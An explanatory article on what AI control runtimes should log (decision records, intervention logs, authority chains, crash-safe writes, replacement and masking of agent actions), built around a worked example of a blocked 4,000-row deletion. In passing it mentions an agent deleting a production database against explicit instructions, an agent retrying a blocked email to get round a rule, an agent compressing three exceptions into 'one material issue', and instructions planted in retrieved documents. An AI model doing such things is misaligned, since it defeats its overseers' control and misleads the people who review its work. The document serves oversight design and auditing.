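# What an AI control runtime must record: decision traces, intervention logs and incident reconstruction

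## What a control runtime does and what it means to reconstruct an intervention

An AI control runtime is software that sits between an AI agent and the systems it acts on. It checks each action the agent proposes before it takes effect, and can allow, block, replace or delay the action, pass it to a person, or stop the run. Any decision other than allowing the action is an intervention. Interventions are hard to investigate because the action an investigator most wants to examine often never took place. To judge whether the runtime acted correctly, someone outside the operating team needs stored evidence of what the agent proposed, why the runtime intervened, and what it did instead.

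### Agents, tool calls and the point of control

An AI agent receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a series of actions to complete it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes agents from older automation by the fact that a language model chooses the actions, their order and their number while the task is running. A payroll script calls the same programs in the same order every month, whereas an agent asked for a quarterly report may query a sales database on one run and fetch competitors' prices from the web on the next.

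A language model by itself only produces output such as text. To delete a record or send an email, it needs tools, which are functions that a developer makes available to it. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and its arguments, and other software carries it out. For Anthropic's Claude models, that software is run by either the customer's application or Anthropic, according to company documentation quoted by Solozobov (2026) in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*. The control runtime sits between the model's request and its execution. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, want system designers to treat the model's output as a proposal and never as a command.

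Designs differ in the verdicts they offer. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) has four: allow, block, escalate to a human, and "sanitize", which lets the action through after removing or limiting part of its content. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) has seven, including a demand for missing evidence and a rollback, which directs recovery after an action has taken effect. Each verdict leaves something different to explain in the record. A block leaves no effect in the target system, a sanitized call leaves an action that differs from the one the agent proposed, and a rollback leaves two effects, the original and its reversal, though an observer may see neither. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) places a similar layer between a robot agent's intention and its physical execution.

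A runtime can check and record only what passes through it, so a missing record does not prove that nothing happened. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent itself calls the checking software and may skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action executes without the check. Even an enforced design can miss changes made by another route, such as a direct edit to the database, and Bhadane and colleagues exclude such changes from their guarantee.

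### Origins

People kept records for later investigators long before AI. Banks keep audit trails of transactions, and aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators can work out what preceded a crash. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed something similar for agents. It assessed identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring that flags or filters the agent's behaviour, and activity logs that record certain inputs and outputs for use after an incident. The logs could also record changes to the agent, such as an update to its model weights.

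Chan and colleagues distinguished monitoring from logging. A system can intervene without keeping a record. For example, a messaging service can run a filter that deletes harmful messages at once and keep no chat history. They noted that some cloud providers already offered business customers language models without stored logs while still monitoring for abuse. They left open how detailed logs should be, because more detailed logs cost more to keep and expose more about the people who use the agent.

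The runtime-governance papers that followed combined checking and recording in one system. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the model-risk group at Barclays bank, records events specific to agents: a goal set, a memory read, a tool invoked, a subordinate agent started. It checks sequences of these events against rules. One example rule requires a manager's approval within 60 seconds of a requested bank transfer, and a missed deadline triggers escalation. Wang and colleagues tested the framework on synthetic scenarios, so its detection rates are weak evidence about live systems. Much of the 2026 work calls for the same caution. Kaptein and colleagues present no experimental results, and Bhadane and colleagues, two of whom work for a vendor, tested their design on 42 scripted cases. These papers are more useful as precise accounts of what a runtime would have to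 do than as evidence of how well one performs.

### The chain from input state to policy update

Suppose a database agent proposes to delete 4,000 customer rows. The runtime instead moves the rows to a quarantine table, where staff can recover them. The next day, the operating team revises the rule that produced this decision.

The chain begins with the input state, which is everything the agent had in front of it when it chose: the task, its standing instructions, the results of earlier steps, and any stored memory. For example, someone may have asked it to clear out inactive accounts, and a query may have returned 4,000 of them. Sharma and Shah would have the system record which documents the agent retrieved and, if software summarized them, the sources and the summarizer's version. An investigator can then establish, without rerunning the model, what the agent could have known. The runtime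 has its own input state, which may differ from the agent's. It might include the fact that the table contains live customer data, or that nobody had approved a deletion.

Next comes the proposed action, which is the deletion exactly as the agent requested it, arguments included, before any check alters it. The runtime then evaluates its rules. Kaptein and colleagues write each rule $j$ as a function

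$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

where $A$ is the agent's identity, $P_i$ the steps it has completed so far, $s^*$ the proposed action, and $\Sigma$ a set of facts shared across all agents, such as which of them have touched restricted data. The result is the probability that the action would violate that rule. The runtime combines the results into one score:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

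If a rule on bulk deletion returns 0.5 and a rule on customer data returns 0.2, the score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6. Reading that as the chance of breaking at least one rule assumes that the violations are independent, but they may well not be if both rules cover the same customer table. In practice, most rules are yes-or-no tests, and a single rule that returns 1 makes the score 1.

Another function turns the score into a verdict, which here is to replace the deletion. A verdict can become outdated before the action is carried out, and Bhadane and colleagues build their design around this problem. In their example, an agent approves an insurance claim at $4,800 under a rule that allows payouts below $5,000 without senior review. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. They separate the approval, a decision that stays in the history, from the allowance, the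 runtime's current permission to proceed. The new estimate cancels the allowance but leaves the approval on file. An investigator who found only the approval could easily conclude that the payment was permitted.

The replacement action is the move to quarantine. No agent proposed it, so responsibility for it lies with whoever wrote and authorized the rule. A verdict to quarantine 4,000 rows does not establish that 4,000 rows reached quarantine, so *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has each enforcing component, such as the one guarding the data, report what it actually did. The system seals those reports with the original decision in a single record.

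The last link, the next day's policy update, is the easiest for a design to leave out. The audit trail in Kaptein and colleagues' framework stores the agent's identity, the steps so far, the shared facts, the proposed action, the score and the intervention. The effect appears only later, as the output of a completed step, and the list does not include the version of the rules. Kaptein and colleagues argue that an auditor can reproduce the scores from the stored inputs, but the auditor also needs the rules that applied at the time. Someone who tested the deletion against the revised rule might get a different verdict and wrongly conclude that the runtime had malfunctioned.

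### Two meanings of "policy"

The word "policy" has two meanings in this literature, and confusing them can make a reconstruction wrong. It can mean the rule set, which is the versioned rules, thresholds and classifiers the runtime uses to judge actions. It can also mean the learned policy, a machine learning term for the agent's tendency to act in certain ways, as determined by its model weights, prompt and memory. Luo and Leon-Garcia use the word in both senses, for the rules their runtime enforces and for a coordinating component trained by reinforcement learning.

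An instruction in a prompt is part of the learned policy, even if it looks like a rule. Kaptein and colleagues point out that telling an agent never to send email without approval makes such proposals rarer but does not block the ones it still makes. After the quarantine, the operating team might lower the number of rows that triggers the rule, which changes the verdict on the same proposal. It might instead add a sentence to the agent's prompt or retrain the model, which changes what the agent proposes. If bulk deletions then disappear from the record, an investigator cannot tell from an entry reading "policy updated" whether the agent stopped proposing them or the runtime stopped intervening.

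The boundary is less clear when the rule set itself contains a trained model, such as a classifier that scores text for leaked personal data. Kaptein and colleagues insist that the same inputs always give the same result, because otherwise nobody could verify the audit log. Luo and Leon-Garcia accept classifiers and even language models as judges, and call the result probabilistic enforcement. Bhadane and colleagues take a middle course, logging the model's score and applying a fixed rule to it, which seems the most practical option for later reconstruction. An investigator can then check that the runtime applied the threshold correctly, though this doesn't show whether the score itself was right.

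### The questions an outsider must be able to answer

Reconstructing an intervention means answering specific questions about it from stored records, without relying on the memory of the people who ran the system. Solozobov asks what the agent did, on whose authority, against which policy and from what reasoning. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. For an intervention, the records must also show what replaced the proposed action and what people changed as a result.

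| Question | Link in the chain | Answer in the deletion case |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent see? | Input state | The task, its instructions and the query result |
| What did it try to do? | Proposed action | Delete 4,000 customer rows |
| Which rule fired? | Rule evaluation and verdict | The bulk-deletion rule, in that day's version |
| Who had authority? | All links | The person who set the task, and the person who authorized the rule |
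| What happened instead? | Replacement action and effect | A move to quarantine, with a count of the rows that arrived |
| What changed afterwards? | Policy update | The revised rule, its author and its date |

Authority is harder to establish than the table suggests, because a system may let someone make a decision they have no authority to make. In another example from Bhadane and colleagues, a junior underwriter approves insurance for a property valued at $8.2 million. The software allows this, but the firm's rules reserve decisions of that size for a senior colleague. Agents add more steps to trace, since a person may delegate to an agent that delegates to others. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that ordinary audit logs and tracing tools capture each local action but not enough to recover how authority passed down such a chain.

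The deletion case resembles a real incident from July 2025, when a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions forbidding such changes. Solozobov observes that an investigator can establish that the agent acted, but perhaps not who authorized the action, which policy applied, or what reasoning led to it.

Failed attempts can matter as much as the final action. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. A log of those two steps looks unremarkable. But the agent may have first tried to send a different email, which a check blocked, before a person approved a reworded second attempt. Without that history, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a retry that got around the rule.

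### Application logs, performance monitoring and decision traces

Most organizations that run agents already collect a lot of data about them, and whether they need more depends on the questions they want to answer. Operators use performance monitoring to check whether the system is running well, through measures such as processor load, memory use and database response times. For the 4,000 rows, it would show a healthy database and perhaps a short burst of writes.

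An application log records only what the software executed. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, states that even a perfect log derived from executed effects captures "what happened, not what was decided." The database's log, for example, would show 4,000 rows moving to a quarantine table. It would contain no deletion, because none took place, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that an agent had asked for one.

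A decision trace shows why an action took effect in place of the one the agent proposed, and on whose authority. It consists of decision records, linked in causal order with the events around them. Each record holds the evidence for one verdict. The intervention log is the subset of these records in which the runtime did something other than permit the proposed action, together with outcomes and follow-up.

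*Brain API* (2026) reports a small test that counts how many of six questions an auditor might ask can be answered from a record alone. A reader can answer all six from the system's own decision record, but only two from a plain log of one proposal and one verdict. The test's setup nearly guarantees this result, because the design, the questions and the comparison all come from the same paper, and four of the questions concern things a plain log never holds. The test illustrates a difference in content between the two records but doesn't measure how real auditors would perform with them.

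Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, uses the term "container fallacy" for inferring that a log or ledger can answer an auditor's question just because it exists. His example is a tool firewall, software that allows or blocks an agent's calls. Its log may show that it permitted a destructive call, and readers naturally assume that the log covers the destruction too, although the firewall recorded only what crossed its boundary. Whether a record is sufficient therefore always depends on the stated question. A record that reads "deletion replaced by quarantine" is enough to show that the runtime intervened, but not that all 4,000 rows survived.

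## The record of a single intervention

A decision record needs separate fields because different questions depend on different facts. Nian and colleagues show that one missing field can make a whole class of questions unanswerable, however many events the system logs. Take a rule $\pi$ that software can check against a log $\mathcal{L}$, such as "no bulk deletion without the table owner's approval". The check requires a set of fields $F_\pi$, which here includes the table, the number of rows and the approver. If any field in $F_\pi$ is absent from every step that could have supplied it, then

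$$\pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

where $\bot$ means that the log cannot settle whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result. In practice, though, it means designers have to choose their questions before they choose their fields, since nobody can reliably add a missing fact to last month's records. The fact may sit in another record. If the approval has a record of its own, the record of the verdict only needs a link to it.

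### What the agent saw

The context field stores the exact text the model received immediately before it proposed the action. Without this text, an investigator cannot tell whether the model ignored an instruction or never received it. This matters most in long runs, where the harness (the program that runs the agent) may shorten earlier material to make room for new text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an audit that uses a stored set of constraints to detect that this shortening dropped a rule. A transcript of the whole run might still contain the dropped rule, so the investigator needs the context as it stood when the model proposed the action.

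Summaries can hide facts. In one of Bhadane and colleagues' examples, software finds three separate exceptions to an insurer's guidelines in a property file, and the agent reduces them to "one material issue". Their runtime stores the exceptions as facts and the summary as the agent's assertion, so the summary cannot overwrite the facts. A runtime can also add text to the agent's context. One intervention in Kaptein and colleagues' framework pauses the agent and may insert a hint about compliance. Unless the record marks the hint as the runtime's, the agent's next proposal will appear unprompted.

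Full contexts take up space and often contain personal data, so a runtime might store only a hash of each one. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and changing a single character of the text changes the code. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) recommends storing hashes instead of raw values for inputs that identify people. If someone later produces a copy of the context, an investigator can compute the copy's hash and compare it with the stored hash. A match shows that the copy is genuine, provided nobody has altered the stored hash.

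Nobody can recover the context from its hash. If the last copy is gone, the hash establishes only that some particular text once existed. Investigators can rarely rebuild the text. If they reran the database agent's query a day later, they would get a different result because the 4,000 rows have moved, and the failed match would not show which part of the text differed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes hashing each segment of the context separately and recording its source. This narrows a mismatch to one segment but doesn't restore that segment's text. It is safer to keep the full copy in a restricted store and put its hash in the decision record.

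### What the agent asked for and what the tool received

The record must include the proposed action's arguments. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the data it returned. They measure separately whether an action appears in the log and whether enough of its fields survive to reconstruct it, and this log would do well only on the first measure. Omitting the arguments does more harm when the runtime blocks a call, because investigators can often recover an executed call's arguments from its effects, but a blocked call has none.

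Even a complete copy of the agent's request may differ from what the tool received. A command passes through several programs before it runs, and each one may reinterpret quotation marks, backslashes or line breaks. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) observed these changes safely by replacing the program that would have executed each command with one that only reported the text it received.

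Yang and colleagues' main dataset contained 47,828 commands from coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, altered 12.0% of the commands that carried code, escape sequences or long text through its Bash tool. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. The data came from six developers at one company using Windows, so the rate may differ elsewhere. However, all ten harnesses they measured changed some commands.

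When software changes a call on its way from the model to the tool, the model can be blamed for a failure it didn't cause. Methods that judged failures from the agent's transcript attributed 95.1% of the production failures to the model, although the path between the model and the tool had caused more than half of them. A decision record should therefore hold both the call the model produced and the call the tool received. If the runtime checks the model's call and a later program alters it, the verdict applies to an action that never ran. Some systems also store the model's written reasoning, but separate tests are needed to determine whether it reflects the real cause of the action.

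### Authority, rules and scores

A record that names only the agent cannot show on whose authority it acted. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Krti Tallam has the runtime store the whole delegation chain, from the person who gave the task through every agent that passed it on. Each party in the chain holds a set of permissions $K_i$, and the last agent may use only those that every party holds and that have not expired:

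$$K^*(\Pi) = \bigcap_i K_i$$

where $\Pi$ is the chain. If a manager may read, edit and delete customer rows but gives an agent permission only to read and edit, the agent cannot delete anything, and neither can any agent it delegates to. An investigator needs the sets as they stood at the time, because someone may have changed a permission since.

The chain shows who could have authorized the action but not whether any of them asked for it. For example, a document the agent retrieved might contain an instruction to delete accounts. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the runtime therefore receives the origin of the instruction along with the proposed action, so that it can determine whether the instruction came from the person in charge or from text the agent came across.

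The record needs to include the version of the rule set and the clause that decided the case. Some products store these separately from the verdicts. According to NVIDIA's *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions* (2026), its OpenShell software logs the destination, port, calling program and verdict for every outbound connection. A separate command lists which revision of the policy was active at each point in the run. An investigator can match the two lists by time, but if a decision was made within moments of a policy change, it could be hard to tell which revision applied. Storing the revision in each entry would make this clear. The connection log's listed fields show that an agent tried to reach a server, but not what it tried to send or what prompted the attempt, although NVIDIA describes the entries as having "full context".

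A score can't be interpreted without its threshold, since 0.6 may lead to a block under one setting and permission under another. The record should also include the score's source. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a paper on a runtime for agents that work on a user's own machine, describes a support agent that may reply to a customer only if a confidence value is at least 0.9. In the paper's formula, that value is one of the arguments the model itself proposes. A record that reads "0.93, allowed" would look like the result of an independent check, even though the score may be the agent's own estimate. When several rules contribute to a verdict, the record should keep each rule's result. Bhadane and colleagues' runtime returns the most restrictive result but logs them all, so an investigator can see whether the verdict depended on a single rule.

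### Verdicts, approvals and overrides

The runtime should log a verdict for every proposal, including those it stops. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) states a theorem that, in its design, each approval, rejection or escalation adds exactly one entry to the log, no other step adds any, and existing entries never change. With such a guarantee, an investigator can learn how many proposals the runtime judged by counting the entries. The theorem concerns the structure of the log, so it doesn't establish that the verdicts were correct.

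When a person takes part, the verdict and the person's decision need separate fields. Solozobov's schema stores the system's original output, what the person chose instead, the person's role and level of authority, the reason, and the time between the two decisions. That interval can help identify a weak review. A manager who approved the deletion of 4,000 rows two seconds after the request appeared probably didn't check which rows. The schema also requires every record to state whether a person overrode the system, even if no one did.

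A single "approved by" field would miss much of what reviewers do. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives a worked example in which software suggests why a machine failed. The software first favours a faulty sensor, with a score of 0.907, over a faulty linkage, at 0.839. A human reviewer rejects one piece of evidence because it doesn't apply to that serial number, then adds evidence that replacing the sensor had not fixed the fault. The sensor's score falls to −1.016, the linkage's stays the same, and the reviewer authorizes the linkage as the cause. The record lists the rejection, the addition and the authorization in order, with a reason for each, so a later reader can see what changed the result and dispute any of them.

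An investigator also needs to know what the reviewer saw. Bhadane and colleagues store a fingerprint of the decision record as the software displayed it, along with the reviewer's claimed authority and the version of the rules. If the screen showed only "one material issue", a careful reviewer could approve the file without learning of the three exceptions. As with the agent's context, the fingerprint is useful only if a copy of the display is also kept.

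### Replacement, outcome and links

The record should include the replacement action's arguments, because the runtime may get them wrong. For example, a rule that turns a deletion into a move has to construct a new command, and a mistake in that command could move too many rows. The record should also include any message the agent received about the change, because the message becomes part of the agent's next context and, in some systems, part of what it later learns from. Jin and colleagues return an explicit message for every denied call, instructing the model not to attempt the same action by other means.

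The outcome field records what happened in the target system, which cannot be established from the verdict alone. Identifiers link the record to the query that preceded the proposal, the approval if there was one, and any later correction. Tallam points out that these links also let an auditor notice when a related record is missing.

### Three published designs

Tallam's design produces one record per decision. For an action $a$, the record is

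$$e(a) = (\Pi, D, C, R, \chi, \mu)$$

with $\Pi$ for the delegation chain, $D$ for the decision, and $C$ for the policy clauses the runtime applied. $R$ holds reports from the four enforcing components, which guard the network, identities, the machines that run the software, and data. $\chi$ is the set of identifiers that link the record to others, and $\mu$ is a cryptographic seal that reveals later alteration. Of the three designs, this one gives the fullest account of authority. It has no component for the agent's context, however, and no separate place for the proposed action and its arguments, although Tallam's claim that an auditor can recompute the decision depends on having the action.

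Agentao spreads the evidence over several events. Each event holds its type, session, turn, time and content. Every executed call $p$ must have three of them in a fixed order:

$$e_d \prec e_s \prec e_t$$

Here $e_d$ is the permission decision, $e_s$ the start of execution, and $e_t$ its completion or failure. A denied or cancelled call has a decision and a cancelled outcome. The published algorithm is less thorough than this rule. It discards a malformed call before writing a permission event, so the trace contains no event for that attempt. When the runtime asks a person for confirmation, the algorithm records that it had to ask but not the person's answer, so an investigator would have to infer approval from the call going ahead.

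The third design, from *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026), records decisions about whether to accept an agent's claim that it has finished a task. A verifier that cannot alter the work checks each claim and admits or withholds it. The minimum trace identifies the run, the task, the preceding event, the responsible owner, the claim and its evidence, the verifier's result, and the reason for any block. This is a useful design for accepting work, but it would not be enough to reconstruct a stopped deletion because it has no required field for tool arguments. It also doesn't yet identify the model, so an investigator could not tell whether a change in behaviour followed a change of model.

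| | Five-plane architecture | Agentao | Verify-gated runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one record covers | One decision about an action | One event in the life of a tool call | One event in the life of a completion claim |
| Authority | Full delegation chain | Active permissions, available to the host application | Owner and accountable party |
| Possible outcomes | A report from each enforcing component | Completed, failed or cancelled | Success, failed, blocked or skipped |
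| Tested on | Synthetic workflows with a simulated agent | Three illustrative cases, no measurements | 1,801 verification events, 17 from production |

None of these tests shows that an outsider could reconstruct a real intervention. Tallam built the core decision software but simulated the agent and the enforcing components. In 1,000 synthetic workflows, a reconstruction from part of the records never omitted an action that had occurred, but a reconstruction that allowed for every conceivable action would also pass that test. Tallam's definition also requires the range of possible actions to narrow as more records become available, whereas the reported test found that the reconstruction never shrank. The results are better evidence for the speed of the decision software, which averaged about 5 to 15 microseconds per decision.

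Jin and colleagues present a support desk, a data analysis tool and a scheduled digest as illustrations, and acknowledge that they measured nothing. Nguyen and Tran have data from a working system, but 1,762 of the 1,801 events came from a single reporting source, so their 99.5% rate of successful verifications is weak evidence about ordinary use. A smaller set of older cases, which contains seven blocked claims from production, is more instructive. The system had recorded a reason for each block, but the reasons were all of the same generic kind, and Nguyen and Tran could not establish the specific causes.

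### Writing before and after the action

The runtime should store its verdict before the action runs and the outcome afterwards. If it stored both at the end, a crash during the action could leave a change in the database with no record of who or what caused it. With the verdict stored first, a crash can still leave the outcome unrecorded, but an investigator can see which action to check. The verdict must reach permanent storage before the action starts, because a crash would erase an entry held only in the runtime's memory.

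Tallam's runtime first creates a provisional record with the enforcement reports blank, then fills them in and seals the result in a second write. Solozobov's schema seals the decision at once and adds later facts as new records that refer to it. Solozobov's approach seems better suited to a crash, because the decision is already sealed when the runtime fails. In Tallam's design, the surviving record may be the provisional one, without the final seal.

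Suppose the runtime stores its verdict on the 4,000 rows, orders the move to quarantine, and crashes before it can record the result. After a restart, the log contains a verdict but no outcome. The move may never have begun, may have stopped partway, or may have finished without the confirmation being recorded. If the runtime always stores a separate start event before it sends the command, a missing start event means the command was never sent, but all three possibilities remain if the log contains a start event and no outcome.

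Agentao requires every start event to have an outcome event, even when a call fails or is cancelled, but a runtime that has crashed cannot write the outcome event. Agentao's published algorithm also adds both events together, after execution. If an implementation followed it literally, a crash during execution would leave only the permission decision in the log.

The safest recovery is to check the database first, because repeating the command without checking could carry it out twice. Bhadane and colleagues address this by recording an unconfirmed action as pending and giving it an idempotency key, an identifier that the receiving system can use to recognize a repeated request. How well this works depends on the receiving system. Some databases can apply a change and record its key in a single transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all, so recovery software can look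 up the key to learn whether all 4,000 rows moved or none did. With weaker systems, someone may discover a duplicate only by comparing the records later.

If the quarantine rule copies the rows and then deletes the originals in a separate step, a crash between the two steps leaves the rows in both tables. Recovery software would need to compare the tables row by row to determine the outcome. It should then record the outcome in a new entry, along with how and when it was determined. Filling in the blank field instead would suggest that the runtime had observed the outcome at the time.

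### When the log cannot be written

A full disk or a lost network connection can prevent the runtime from recording its actions while leaving it able to act. The runtime can then either halt (fail closed) or continue without a record (fail open). *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a runtime that completes a list of obligations before it carries out a permitted action. If it cannot complete a mandatory obligation, the action fails. A designer could therefore make the runtime fail closed by making the log entry a mandatory obligation.

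The case for halting is that nobody can audit an unrecorded period. An investigator could not tell whether the runtime failed to log an action or someone later deleted the record, and an agent or intruder that could disable the log could act unseen. But halting means that a fault in the log store would stop every agent that depends on it, including any in the middle of work that is dangerous to leave unfinished, such as moving patients' records between systems. Waiting for the log in normal conditions is much less disruptive. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action in advance and writing a protected record of it.

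How a runtime should respond to a logging failure depends on the action. It could let an agent continue to read public documents but refuse deletions and payments, following Bhadane and colleagues' principle that irreversible actions need stricter control. It could also store entries on a local disk for a limited time and halt when that space runs out. The runtime can still block actions, because a block changes nothing in the target system, though an investigator may never learn of the attempt. A replacement is itself an action, so the runtime should treat it like any other and hold the quarantine until it can record the verdict.

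Halting is less effective if the second write fails, because the rows have already moved and the runtime can only hold the agent's next action until it has stored the outcome. Operators should record in advance which behaviour they have chosen. Solozobov's schema has a field for this at each connection between systems, with the values fail open, fail closed, degrade and retry. An investigator who finds a gap in the record can then at least tell whether the runtime was supposed to be acting during it.

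### The deletion record in full

For the database example, the complete record might look like this. The names, times and thresholds are illustrative.

| Field | Stored value | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Decision 2071 in run 318; follows query 2070; idempotency key 2071-Q | Before |
| Agent | Database agent, with its model version and prompt version 9 | Before |
| Context | Full copy in a restricted store, plus its hash; includes the task "clear out inactive accounts" and the query result | Before |
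| Authority | Operations manager to database agent; permission to read, move and delete customer rows until 18:00 | Before |
| Origin of instruction | The operations manager's request | Before |
| Proposed action | Delete rows from the customer table where the last login was before 1 May 2024; 4,000 rows match | Before |
| Runtime's own inputs | The table holds live customer data; no approval for a deletion on file | Before |
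| Rules | Rule set 14; bulk-deletion rule, clause 3; customer-data rule, clause 1 | Before |
| Scores and threshold | 0.5 for bulk deletion and 0.2 for customer data; combined score 0.6; clause 3 applies above 0.5 | Before |
| Verdict | Replace, at 14:03:07 | Before |
| Human approval or override | None | Before |
| Replacement action | Move the same 4,000 rows to the quarantine table, under a rule authorized by the head of data | Before |
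| Start | Command sent at 14:03:08 | Before |
| Command received | Identical to the replacement action | After |
| Outcome | Completed at 14:03:11; 4,000 rows in quarantine, none of them left in the customer table | After |
| Message to the agent | Rows quarantined, not deleted | After |
| Follow-up | Link to the rule change made the next day | After |

The separate scores show that neither rule exceeded the threshold by itself, which can't be seen from the combined score. The runtime would have let the deletion through if either rule had returned zero, and the team that revised the bulk-deletion rule the next day would want to know that.

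If the record omitted the arguments of the proposed action, that field would read only "delete rows from the customer table". The record would still show that the agent attempted a deletion and that 4,000 rows reached quarantine. If some of those rows turned out to belong to active customers, the agent may have chosen the wrong date, or the runtime may have made an error when it turned the deletion into a move. The investigator could see which rows moved but not which rows the agent tried to delete, and so could not tell whether to correct the agent or the runtime.

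If the record includes the arguments but lacks the authority field, it still identifies the agent, the rule and the person who authorized the rule, and the context still contains the manager's request. But it doesn't show whether the manager was entitled to have customer rows deleted, or whether the agent's permission had expired by 14:03. The quarantine would look like a precaution against a legitimate request, even if it had stopped a deletion that nobody in the chain had the authority to order. In that case, the operators would also need to find out how the agent obtained its access.

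The record needs the field for human approval or override even though its value is "none". Without it, an investigator cannot rule out that an engineer on duty saw the alert and chose quarantine manually after the rule had called for a simple block. In that case, the rule would not be the source of the replacement, and the team might spend the next day revising a clause that did not produce the result they wanted to change.

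## Recording replacement actions and policy updates

As the deletion case showed, a log of executed actions leaves out what the agent tried to do. Over thousands of decisions, such a log mixes the agent's behavior with the runtime's, and nobody can separate the two unless the log also includes the proposed actions. The operating team's responses to an intervention can be similarly hard to tell apart, because adding a rule and retraining the agent can have the same visible effect.

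### How replacement changes what runs

Suppose the agent proposes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $p(a \mid s)$. The state is everything that bears on the decision, such as the query result and the permissions in force. A check $\varphi(s,a)$ returns 1 if the runtime accepts the action and 0 if it rejects it, and a function $g(s,a)$ supplies the replacement for a rejected action. The action that runs is

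$$a_{\text{run}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1 \\ g(s,a) & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=0 \end{cases}$$

An action $b$ can therefore run either because the agent proposed it and the check accepted it, or because the agent proposed something else and $g$ turned that into $b$. Adding the two gives the probability that $b$ runs:

$$q(b \mid s) = \varphi(s,b)\,p(b \mid s) + \sum_{a:\,\varphi(s,a)=0} p(a \mid s)\,\mathbf{1}[g(s,a)=b]$$

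where the last factor is 1 if $g$ turns $a$ into $b$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that for inactive accounts, the agent proposes deletion 40% of the time, proposes quarantine 10% of the time, and asks the manager the remaining 50%. The runtime replaces every proposed deletion with a quarantine and allows the other actions. Deletion then never runs, and quarantine runs 50% of the time, although the agent proposed it only 10% of the time.

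If every replacement would itself pass the check, the total probability that moves from one action to another equals the probability of a rejection:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_b \left|\,p(b \mid s) - q(b \mid s)\,\right| = \sum_{a:\,\varphi(s,a)=0} p(a \mid s)$$

Both sides are 0.4 in the example. The two distributions match only if the agent never proposes an action that the runtime rejects. Nobody can infer the proposals from the executed actions, because an agent that proposed quarantine half the time and never proposed deletion would leave the same log.

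### Replacement, projection and masking

Much of the theory of replacement actions comes from safe reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, using a numerical reward, while trying to keep it away from dangerous actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, described a "shield", software that either limits the agent to safe actions in advance or corrects an unsafe choice afterwards. Engineers compute the shield from formal safety rules and a simplified model of the environment. Researchers are still developing the idea, for example in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

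One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples shows why a record needs more than the two actions. A controller opens and closes the valve of a 100-litre water tank. Once open, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to two litres may flow in each second. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An investigator who read "level 94, opening blocked" might think the shield had made a mistake, because the tank still had room for six litres. The investigator also needs the shield's model of the tank and the rule against overflowing. The shield tracks how long ago the valve last moved, so it can give different verdicts on the same proposal at the same water level. A runtime that keeps this kind of state between decisions should store it in the decision record.

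*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 works and sorts them by what happens to an unsafe action. In action replacement, the software swaps the unsafe action for a safe one, which may be a fixed fallback or a random draw from the safe actions. In the paper's formula, the replacement depends only on the state. In the database runtime, it also depends on the proposed action, because the quarantine has to move the rows the agent tried to delete.

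Action projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one:

$$g(s,a) = \underset{\hat a:\;\varphi(s,\hat a)=1}{\arg\min}\; \operatorname{dist}(a,\hat a)$$

Projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one, so if an agent proposes a refund of $6,000 and the limit is $5,000, the refund becomes $5,000. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projected actions cluster at the limit of what is allowed. A log of executed refunds would therefore contain many of exactly $5,000, and a reader could easily think the agent had proposed that amount each time. Projection also requires a way to measure the distance between actions, which may not exist for separate choices such as deleting a table or emailing a manager. Small numerical errors can make the calculation fail, and the software must then use an earlier result or a fallback. The log should record when this happens, because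 the action that runs is then not the closest safe one.

Action masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses and rescales the remaining probabilities:

$$p_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,p(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b:\,\varphi(s,b)=1} p(b \mid s)}$$

With deletion masked, the database agent would choose quarantine 17% of the time and ask the manager 83% of the time. With replacement, the same agent under the same check did each 50% of the time, so an investigator needs to know which method was in use. Masking leaves no rejected proposal to record. Similarly, if the deletion tool were removed from the list offered to a language model, the log would never contain an attempted deletion, even if the model would have attempted one at every opportunity.

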